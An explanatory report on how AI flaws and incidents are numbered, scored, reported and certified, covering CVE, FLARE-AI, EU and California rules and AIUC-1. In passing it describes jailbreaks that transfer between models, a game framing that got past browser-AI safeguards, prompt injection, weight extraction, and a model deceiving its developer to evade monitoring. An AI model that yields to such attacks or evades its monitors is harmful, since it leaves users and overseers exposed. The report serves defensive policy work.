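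The CVE programme held an online forum on AI in July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The forum was mostly about AI systems that find flaws in other software. The notes from the CVE Program (2026) mention prompt attacks and data leaks only briefly, among the new risks that participants listed in a survey. Participants reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

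### Red Hat's "hazards"

Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who worked at the software company Red Hat, had proposed in 2024 that safety faults should have a system of their own. They wanted to keep CVE for security flaws in AI and call the rest "hazards", which they defined as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design. This is narrower than the usual meaning in safety engineering. Drawing on earlier work by Sven Cattell and colleagues, they suggested copying most of CVE's machinery:

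- A neutral committee would give each confirmed hazard a number, called a CFE (for "common flaws and exposures").
- A panel would settle disputes between the person reporting a hazard and the model's maker.
- A format called HEX would tell customers whether a hazard affected their use of the model.
- Every model would come with a standard document, a model card, that stated what it was for and what its maker would not try to fix.

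The system would suit the pharmacy better than CVE does. The committee wouldn't need to find an attacker or a security policy. If the supplier objected that the parent had picked out one bad conversation, the panel could ask for the supplier's own test data to see how often the fault occurred. The pharmacy could use HEX to tell its customers that it had added a check on doses and that the hazard no longer affected them.

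The weak point of the proposal by Sidhpurwala and colleagues is the model card, because the model's maker would write the scope and a report that fell outside it would probably be closed as invalid. One of the paper's examples is a model whose card states that it has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. A supplier could also exclude medical advice, even though parents would still ask the model about fevers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also expected reports to be hard to sort, since the person who finds a flaw often can't tell whether it concerns safety or security.

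Two years later, the separation they wanted is more evident than the shared numbers. The CVE rules of August 2026 still centre on confidentiality, integrity and availability. OpenAI's policy directs safety reports elsewhere but doesn't provide public numbers for them. In 2026 Longpre and colleagues were still proposing a common system for reporting AI flaws.

### Can a score measure harm?

OWASP has a project to adapt severity scores to AI, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which starts from CVSS and adds factors specific to AI agents, such as how independently they act and which tools they can use. These factors help in scoring prompt injection, where the damage depends on what the attacker can make the agent do. Among the records under CWE-1427, a flaw that revealed a chat assistant's hidden instructions scored 4.3 on CVSS 3.1, while the Kiro flaw, which let an attacker run commands,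 scored 8.8.

Scoring the pharmacy's chatbot would require a different approach. Under FIRST's specification, scorers assume the reasonable worst case. For any chatbot that discusses medicines, that is a death, so a product that fails once in a hundred million conversations might score as high as one that fails every day. A useful score would have to include how often the fault occurs and how many people it could reach. Someone would also have to decide how many upset stomachs are as bad as one death. CVSS involves similar choices, such as giving a high loss of confidentiality a value of 0.56, but its users rarely have to think about them.

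Security's severity scores are also more subjective than their decimal places suggest, as Microsoft and NIST's disagreement over Copilot showed. They also depend on the version of the scale. Moving from CVSS 3.1 to 4.0 lowers the Kiro flaw from 8.8 to 7.5 and raises the flaw that revealed hidden instructions from 4.3 to 5.3. At the July forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA said that AI-assisted reports can inflate severity, particularly when someone just asks a model for a score. Models may do better when they assess each part of the vector against written criteria. People would benefit from this method too, but it wouldn't have settled the Copilot case, where Microsoft and NIST disagreed about individual parts of the vector.

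These disagreements may become harder to see. Until April 2026, NIST gave its own score to every vulnerability submitted to its database, even when the CNA had already supplied one. It no longer does so routinely, because it cannot keep up.

### The flood of 2026

CISA pays MITRE to run the CVE programme, and in April 2025 the contract came close to expiring. The near-lapse led other groups to launch their own numbering systems, according to SC Media's *AI, funding concerns threaten future of CVE program* (2026). So far these have stayed close to the original. GCVE, for example, lists the Copilot flaw as GCVE-0-2025-32711, with the same digits, and the EU's vulnerability database is built around CVE numbers. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who oversees the work at CISA, said that contracts and funding were secure and that "funding has never been an issue" (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies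 to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). By August she had acknowledged that the near-lapse reminded people how much they depended on the programme.

AI has made vulnerabilities much easier to find. In February FIRST forecast 50,000 new CVE records for 2026, and another forecaster, Jerry Gamblin, expected 70,135. By 13 November the security company VulnCheck had already counted 100,222 (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Google's monthly figures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

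More records don't necessarily mean more danger. Gamblin told the July forum that CVE exists to give things names, and that a longer list partly shows that people have become better at finding and documenting flaws. According to VulnCheck, the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. At that rate, if the number of new vulnerabilities doubles, so does the number exploited, and somebody has to go through the rest to find them.

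Some of the records describe flaws that don't exist. The security company JFrog examined 55 CVE records from a single online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them (Constantin, 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*). The invented records still reached the US government's database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10. Madison Ficorilli of GitHub, which had issued more than 7,000 CVE numbers by August, said that AI-generated reports had become mostly valid since the spring. The bad ones had also become more convincing, so maintainers sometimes found it quicker to "fix" a doubtful flaw than to disprove it.

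Analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database "enrich" CVE records by adding severity scores and lists of affected products. According to NIST (2026), submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 they have given priority to three groups, which AlgeriaTech lists as vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those in software that the federal government uses, and those in critical software. The rest go into the database marked "lowest priority". NIST also moved its backlog from before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". Even if the analysts matched their 2025 total this year, they would enrich less than half of the new vulnerabilities.

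The CVE programme has responded partly by letting OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities that their models find in certain other organisations' software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires the companies to have people validate the findings, to supply reproducible evidence, and to give suppliers without a CNA 72 hours to choose one. The pilot will run for six months before a review. Mascellino (2026) reported in September, in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, that CISA had also published a framework for improving the quality of CVE records. Katie Noble, who works at Intel and sits on the programme's board, said in August, "I don't think it is capable of keeping up at this point."

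A numbering system for AI safety faults would require more work per report than CVE does. A good report of a software vulnerability includes a demonstration, and a maintainer can often confirm the flaw by running it once. A reviewer would need about 600 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the pharmacy chatbot's fault, and would have to check the dose in every one. If AI faults were reported as often as software vulnerabilities were in August, and each needed that many conversations, the total would exceed six million a month. Software could run and grade most of them, but people would still have to check the grading and settle disputes, and CVE is already short of people for that kind of work.

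## Reporting AI flaws and incidents

The person who finds a flaw has to report it to someone who can fix it before anyone can assign it an identifying number. People in information security argued for years about whom to tell and when to inform the public. AI researchers can send a report to at least a dozen places, and a flaw that affects several companies may need a separate report to each.

### How security settled who tells whom

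In the early 1990s, people who found security flaws in software usually told the vendor or CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Some got tired of waiting for fixes and turned to full disclosure, which meant publishing every detail immediately, often on Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993. They argued that customers had a right to protect themselves and that publicity forced vendors to act. Vendors objected that attackers read the list too. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy".

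Coordinated disclosure was the compromise. If thirty router makers use a component with a flaw, the finder can tell CERT/CC, which works out which makers are affected, contacts them privately and agrees on a publication date with them. A deadline stops a slow vendor from delaying publication indefinitely. CERT/CC adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000, and Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has used 90 days since 2014. The deadline can be much shorter if attackers already know about the flaw, because secrecy then mostly keeps customers from learning about it.

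Companies also began paying for reports of security flaws. Netscape offered a bug bounty for its browser in 1995, and thousands of organisations now run bounty or disclosure programmes. Researchers still risked prosecution for probing systems without permission, so many companies offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

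Article 14 of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. This requirement has applied since 11 September 2026, according to the closing articles reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 8 (Art. 66 - 71)*.

People who test AI for safety have less protection than security researchers. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, wrote that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws, and that Congress had encouraged protections for security research but not for AI safety research. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that many vendors have no official channel for reporting jailbreaks. Vendors that have one almost always require a non-disclosure agreement,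 which can stop the finder from ever warning governments or other developers.

### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, bounty platforms, child safety groups and CERT/CC.

Four of the systems belong to AI developers and accept reports only about their own products. The others accept reports about anyone's products and include 0DIN (Mozilla's bounty programme for AI) and three public collections: the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID); the AI Incident Database (AIID), which gathers cases from the news; and AIAAIC, a repository that independent researchers started.

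| System | Accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports | Sharing with others | Route to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI (content form) | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
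| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No | Yes | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No | No | Yes |
| 0DIN | All three, but only incidents already reported | 9 | 10 | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIID | All three | 7 | 19 | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIAAIC | All three | 9 | 10 | No | No | Yes |
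| OECD | All three | 7 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only three systems allow anonymous reports. Nine have a route to publication and eight have a procedure for sharing reports, but these figures make the situation look better than it is because they don't measure how often anyone uses the procedures. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

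They describe five problems for anyone designing a better system:

1. People don't know where to report. Many AI researchers were unaware of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and unsure what would happen to a report afterwards.
2. The systems differ in what they accept and how they classify it. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, for example, but its bounty programme covers only three.
3. The forms often miss details that engineers need. Someone can use Claude through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name.
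4. Recipients rarely pass reports on, so the finder has to fill in several forms.
5. Few forms give guidance on evidence that is illegal even to possess, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Among the 12, only AIID's does.

### When one flaw affects many companies

A flaw in one model can reach many products because other companies build on that model. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, says that people who report a problem in one system usually don't check whether other vendors' systems have the same weakness.

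Flaws can also spread between models that different companies trained separately. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of odd-looking text that made those models answer forbidden requests. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, although the researchers had no access to the inner workings of either. The models were similar enough to fail in similar ways, even though the companies had not copied a faulty file from each other. More recently, *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX could get past the safeguards of several web browsers with built-in AI, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, by convincing the model that it was playing a game.

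Reporting to one vendor at a time works badly when several products share a flaw. Someone who tells only OpenAI leaves Perplexity's users exposed, and if OpenAI fixes the flaw and publishes the details, attackers learn what to try on Comet. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. The finder may also have signed an agreement that forbids telling other vendors.

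### One report through FLARE-AI

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that people could fill in one form and send the result to several recipients. Their paper includes a sample report about an attack on OpenAI's models. By sending carefully chosen queries through the ordinary programming interface, the reporter worked out part of the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The form has eight steps:

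- Step 1: The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone use it with bad intent? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? The sample answers are yes, yes and no. A yes to the last question would end the report and direct the person to the proper authorities.
- Step 2: The reporter gives contact details and identifies the affected system, in this case GPT-3.5-Turbo.
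- Steps 3 to 7: The reporter describes the flaw, its effects, the evidence and any plans to publish. The sample rates the severity as high and the flaw as uncommon, and the reporter intends to publish within 30 days. Because of the second answer in step 1, there are also questions about the attacker's aims and the access required.
- Step 8: The software produces a file that other organisations' computers can read and suggests where to send it. The reporter can choose recipients or just download the file.

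The FLARE-AI report form has up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. This was a compromise between people who file reports, who wanted a short form, and people who receive them, who wanted detail. FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports, so it doesn't create a central list of unfixed flaws for attackers to steal.

A remaining weakness is that FLARE-AI can miss affected developers, because it chooses developers based on the systems that the reporter names. The sample unintentionally shows this. It names only OpenAI's system, but it closely matches an attack that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2024, which also worked on Google's PaLM-2. Google would find out only if the reporter added its model or another recipient passed the report on.

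Someone reporting the pharmacy chatbot's dangerous doses would skip the questions about attackers but would find it harder to show how often the fault occurs. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), an earlier proposal behind FLARE-AI, recommends that reports about a model's outputs include statistics on how often bad ones appear. FLARE-AI makes these statistics optional, which is sensible because a parent who has seen one wrong answer can't supply a rate.

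OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, MITRE, CERT/CC, AIID and the OECD all helped design FLARE-AI, and several of them have committed to connecting their systems to it. When it launched on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. FLARE-AI is confirmed to connect to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff will review the reports and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with all the affected vendors. This could solve the problem in the sample report, because they would look for other affected models. They can also issue CVE numbers for security flaws like the one reported.

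Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI by filing flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

If FLARE-AI does bring in more reports, its recipients will have more to review. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that such schemes can struggle with large numbers of minor reports and need credible organisations behind them. Bug bounties already receive too many reports, and *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes machine-written ones overloading security teams. FLARE-AI makes it easy to send one report to many recipients, so a bad report could waste time at all of them. Some of the researchers consulted suggested detecting reports that differ only in the wording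 of a prompt, which would at least reduce duplicates.

### The OECD's framework and security teams

In February 2025, the OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents so that countries and institutions could record the same facts about each one. Its 29 fields cover more kinds of information than any of the other 11 systems in the survey. Some governments, including the Dutch, use it to share information internally, but the public can't yet use it to submit reports. ISO and the European standards body ETSI have considered building on it.

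A post on the OECD's own site, *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, argues that the framework lacks information that security teams need. It gives three accidents and three attacks as examples:

| Accident | Attack |
|---|---|
| A traffic camera read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and an unrelated person was fined | Fraudsters in China allegedly used AI face-swapping to get past facial recognition |
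| Alexa suggested a dangerous TikTok challenge to a ten-year-old girl | A hate campaign allegedly caused Google to show antisemitic images for "Jewish baby strollers" |
| A Character.ai chatbot allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide | Fraudulent prompts allegedly made an AI trading agent transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency |

After the face-swapping fraud, a security team would want to know how easily someone else could repeat it, how many people know the method and which other products use the same component. The team needs these facts to judge whether a public warning would help customers more than attackers. The same questions would be mostly pointless for the traffic camera, and requiring answers to them on a form could distract from the important questions of who was harmed and how.

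The post proposes either leaving security incidents out of the framework or adding extra fields that appear only for them. Extra fields seem better, because two separate systems would make people guess at the start whether an attacker was involved. FLARE-AI already works roughly this way. This approach could also fill a gap in the existing forms, because only two of the 12 systems, CERT/CC's and Google's, include a question about whether the flaw is already public.

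### Legal duties in late 2026

Most of these channels are voluntary, but Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure. According to AI CERTs, providers have two days to report widespread infringements or damage to critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen to report other serious outcomes. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a September notice about draft guidance and a reporting template, said the Commission wanted its approach to align with the OECD's framework.

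The notice gave August 2026 as the start date, and the duty in Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August, but it covers hardly any systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the chapter containing Article 73. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply will generally remain exempt unless its design changes significantly.

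The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually report to the EU's AI Office, which will inform the national authority. This should help when one product causes incidents in several countries.

Under a separate duty in Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

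California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Members of the public can report incidents to the same office, but the threshold is so high that the pharmacy chatbot's faulty doses would almost certainly not qualify.

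Congress is considering federal reporting rules. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages* describes a bill that would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, introduced in June 2026, also covers less serious problems. According to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross' *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, it would direct NIST to set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws, modelled on its database of software vulnerabilities. A draft from the House Science Committee (2026) would let NIST modify an existing database or have another organisation run a new one. The second option may appeal to NIST because it can no longer keep up with the software vulnerabilities it already receives.

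## Certificates for AI: ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

In information security, customers who want assurance before they buy usually ask the supplier for an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. Both now have AI counterparts. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the management-system approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which take actions such as issuing refunds as well as writing text. Its publisher promotes it as a "SOC 2 for AI agents".

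### How a company gets an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

Suppose the company that makes the clinic's booking software wants to be certified. It first decides the scope, which might cover the booking service and the staff who run it, but not payroll. It then assesses the risks to information within that scope. For example, if a stranger might be able to read patients' files through the website, the company estimates how likely this is and how much damage it would do, and compares the result with its own criteria for acceptable risk.

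Next, the company chooses controls, the measures that reduce its risks. The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 has an annex of 93 controls for such things as backups, access rights and the handling of vulnerabilities. The company doesn't have to adopt them all, but it must write a Statement of Applicability that gives its reason for including or leaving out each one. Managers accept whatever risk remains, and the company audits itself before an outside auditor arrives.

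The certifier audits the company in two stages. The auditors first read its documents, then interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow them. If the company requires departing employees' accounts to be closed within a day, the auditors might pick twenty people who left and check when their accounts were closed. The company has to correct any serious failure before it receives the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year and a full one before renewal.

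None of this sets a minimum level of security for the booking software. Two companies can hold the same certificate with different scopes, controls and definitions of acceptable risk. A clinic has to ask its supplier for the scope and the Statement of Applicability to find out what the certificate covers.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. A company seeking this certificate goes through the same steps: scope, risk assessment, choice of controls, Statement of Applicability, internal audit, and outside audit. The annex is shorter, with 38 controls on topics such as training data quality, records of system behavior, and information for users.

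The main addition in ISO/IEC 42001 is an impact assessment. ISO/IEC 27001 has a company consider mostly what could happen to information it is responsible for, while ISO/IEC 42001 also requires it to consider what its AI could do to individuals, groups and society. The supplier of the pharmacy's chatbot would therefore have to consider how a wrong dose could harm a child with a fever, even if the supplier itself would lose nothing. The supplier would still decide how often a wrong dose was acceptable.

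### Suprema's certificate

Suprema, a South Korean company that sells face and fingerprint recognition systems for access control, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in July 2026. The certificate covers the AI used in its BioStation and BioEntry products and its BioStar platform, according to *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* (Lagonsin, 2026). An accredited certifier examined Suprema's policies, risk controls and oversight, and who is accountable for them. Suprema already held certificates for information security and privacy management.

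The certificate doesn't cover how well the products recognise people. Suppose a face reader wrongly matches one in every 100,000 pairs of different faces. If it compares each visitor with the stored faces of 500 employees, it has about a 0.5% chance of opening the door to any given stranger. A hospital choosing a reader would want to know this figure and whether it is higher for some groups of people. An auditor might check that Suprema measures such errors and that somebody reviews them, but the certificate sets no limit on them.

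Suprema's chief executive, Hanchul Kim, said customers need to know that the AI is "not only accurate, it is also governed responsibly", and that ISO/IEC 42001 provides the independent verification. The certificate verifies only governance, so customers need separate tests for accuracy. Lagonsin also points out that the certificate isn't regulatory approval, though it may help Suprema satisfy buyers in government, healthcare and finance, which is Suprema's commercial reason for getting one.

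### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. It adds to the general ISO rules for certifying management systems, which already cover impartiality and forbid certifiers from advising clients on the systems they will certify. ISO/IEC 42006 covers what an audit team must know about AI. An auditor who has spent years checking passwords and backups may not notice, for example, that a company tested its model on its training data. The standard also covers how certifiers should calculate the time an audit needs.

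An accreditation body can use these requirements to decide whether a certifier is competent, which partly answers Desai's question about who audits the AI auditors. Accounting firms are entering this market too. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported one such accreditation in July. Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certifier's customer is still the company it examines, and the audit still doesn't test the model.

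### SOC 2, an accountant's opinion

A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on the controls at a service provider, such as a cloud-storage company. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, and licensed independent accountants apply them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The criteria cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether the system processes data correctly. Only the security criteria are required.

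Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* calls SOC 2 an "assertion-based examination". Managers of the company being examined describe their system and assert that its controls meet the criteria, and the accountant checks the assertion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. If the booking company asserts that it reviews everyone's access each quarter, the accountant preparing a Type 2 report asks for records of those reviews.

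Unlike a certificate, a Type 2 report lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions found. Customers have to read the report to benefit from this, but many just check that the supplier has one.

The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments on a draft until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

### AIUC-1's requirements and tests

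The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) reported that the investors included Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, and that the company planned to combine insurance, audits and certification to help businesses adopt AI agents. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

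One AIUC-1 requirement is that the vendor appoint outside experts to test for hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, at least every three months. This is mandatory for agents that generate text or speech. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, the vendor should keep records of the testers' qualifications, independence and results. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* also lists similar quarterly tests of tool calls (the commands an agent sends to other software) and documented plans for dealing with failures.

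The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes several steps in the certification process. AIUC helps the vendor fix gaps, including missing policies and technical safeguards. It then tests the agent for prompt injection, leaked data, harmful outputs and other problems. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent and its vendor meet the standard. *AIUC-1 Certification*, by Fin, a company whose own agent is certified, says the whole process takes about four to ten weeks.

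The tests draw on a library of more than 5,000 scenarios, which AIUC expands every quarter. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* cautions that this number measures coverage across types of attack, and that many scenarios are variations on one technique, such as the same hidden instruction in another language. Human testers add multi-step attacks. For a vendor, the total matters less than whether the scenarios match its agent's tools, since an agent that talks to callers and an agent that runs code have different weaknesses.

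KPMG (2026) announced in August that AIUC had certified aIQ Capture, one of KPMG's agents, and said that the agent had gone through more than 900 technical tests, including some for hallucinations, prompt injection and content safety. Even if it passed all 900 and they all resembled ordinary use, the 3/*n* rule would only show that it fails less than about 0.33% of the time, or once in 300 tasks. The bound for any one kind of failure is looser because fewer tests cover it. If 225 of the tests involved prompt injection, the bound for that would be 1.3%, though the rule doesn't strictly apply to hostile tests.

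A KPMG executive was sensibly modest about the certificate, saying in a statement in CFO Dive that keeping confidence in the agent will require "continued monitoring, testing and human accountability". By contrast, Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that its certificate "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely", which no series of tests can establish.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor has to pass technical tests every quarter to keep it. This is an improvement on an annual audit, because a vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year. However, Mindgard could not find a published procedure for a vendor that fails a quarterly test, so a customer can't tell how long a failing agent might remain certified. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so two vendors certified in different quarters may have met different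 requirements. The January 2026 edition, for example, changed dozens of requirements and added a group for voice agents.

Customers also need to check what the vendor submitted for certification. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. If a bank bought a certified customer-service agent and connected it to its payment system, it would be using a setup that nobody had tested. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society, whereas Mindgard describes adversarial tests as essential for safety. The rigour may therefore vary from one control to another, and a customer should ask to see the tests.

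| | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How an organisation manages information security | How an organisation manages AI | A service provider's controls | A chosen AI agent and the controls around it |
| Examiner | Certifier | Certifier | Licensed accountant | Auditor, with technical tests by AIUC |
| Who checks the examiner | Accreditation body | Accreditation body | State licensing boards and peer reviewers | AIUC |
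| Standard set of attacks on the product | No | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Three-year certificate | Three-year certificate | Opinion on a date or a past period | One-year certificate with quarterly tests |

### Who gains from an AIUC-1 certificate?

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The security researcher Zack Korman sees a conflict of interest at every step.

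AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC. Insurers played a similar role in the early days of UL. But AIUC reportedly isn't a licensed insurer. According to Mindgard, it designs the cover, sets the price and earns a commission, while a partner such as Beazley issues the policy and pays the claims. AIUC may also earn a bonus if claims are low.

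Suppose a vendor pays a premium of $100,000, AIUC's commission is 15%, and the vendor's agent then causes a loss of $2 million. AIUC has earned $15,000, and its partner has to pay the claim. AIUC might lose its bonus, and a run of such losses could end the partnership, so it has some reason to refuse a dangerous agent. But that reason is weaker than it would be if AIUC paid claims itself, and AIUC receives its commission before any losses occur.

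The first step of the process is also a problem because AIUC's staff help a vendor fix its gaps and then test the result, so they are partly judging their own work. A certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 is not allowed to do this. The separate auditor provides some protection, but AIUC decides who can be an auditor.

Several other parties have something to sell:

| Party | Role | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
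| Schellman, BDO, Grant Thornton and other auditors | Audit vendors against AIUC-1 | Fees from the vendors they audit |
| KPMG | Holds a certificate and belongs to the group that advises on AIUC-1 | A credential to show clients |
| AICPA | Writes the SOC 2 criteria and works with AIUC | New business for its members |
| BSI | Audits for AIUC-1, certifies management systems and sells its own AI schemes | Fees from each |
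| Mindgard | Criticises AIUC's structure and explains how to prepare for its tests | Sells a testing product to vendors that want to pass |

Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC approved, sells both kinds of AI certification and recommends that companies get both. The technical argument for this is sound, since ISO/IEC 42001 covers the organisation and AIUC-1 covers the agent. Getting both also doubles the number of audits. AIUC has since approved several more firms, and Sensiba has announced that it has provisional approval. More auditors would normally give vendors more choice, but that would also help a vendor looking for an easy audit.

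### The accountants join

On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). They called it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification is still being piloted, and the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, expects a full launch in early 2027.

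The combination makes practical sense because an agent that handles refunds, for example, depends on ordinary controls, such as limits on who can change its instructions, as well as on its resistance to prompt injection. One engagement could cover both, and the customer would have one set of documents to read. The AICPA also brings a code of ethics and peer review, in which accounting firms examine samples of each other's work.

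The partnership gives AIUC the backing of an established professional body. But "independent" needs some qualification, because AIUC still has an interest in insuring the agents and the AICPA's members earn fees from the examinations. The partnership would reduce the conflict of interest more if the AICPA took over approving auditors or had someone other than AIUC run the tests.

Vendors are already getting certified before the launch. BlackLine, which sells financial software, announced an AIUC-1 certificate in November, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2026), and described itself as the first "agentic financial operations platform" to have one. KPMG was the first of the four largest accounting firms to get the certificate, and Fieldguide was the first platform for audit and advisory work to do so. These narrow "firsts" suggest that vendors value the certificate as a way to stand out,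 an advantage they will lose as more competitors get one.

### BSI's schemes for AI products

The British Standards Institution (BSI) wrote the predecessor of ISO/IEC 27001 and now also certifies companies. In October 2026 it launched three AI assurance schemes, which cover high-risk biometrics, the performance of large language models, and risk management for products, according to Singal (2026) in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

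The first two schemes could fill part of the gap that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves. With them, a company like Suprema could show how its face readers perform as well as how it manages them. Their value will depend on the tests. A hospital would learn much more from a scheme that requires a stated error rate on faces the maker has never seen than from one in which the maker supplies its own results. Judging by its name, the third scheme seems closer to a process audit of an individual product.

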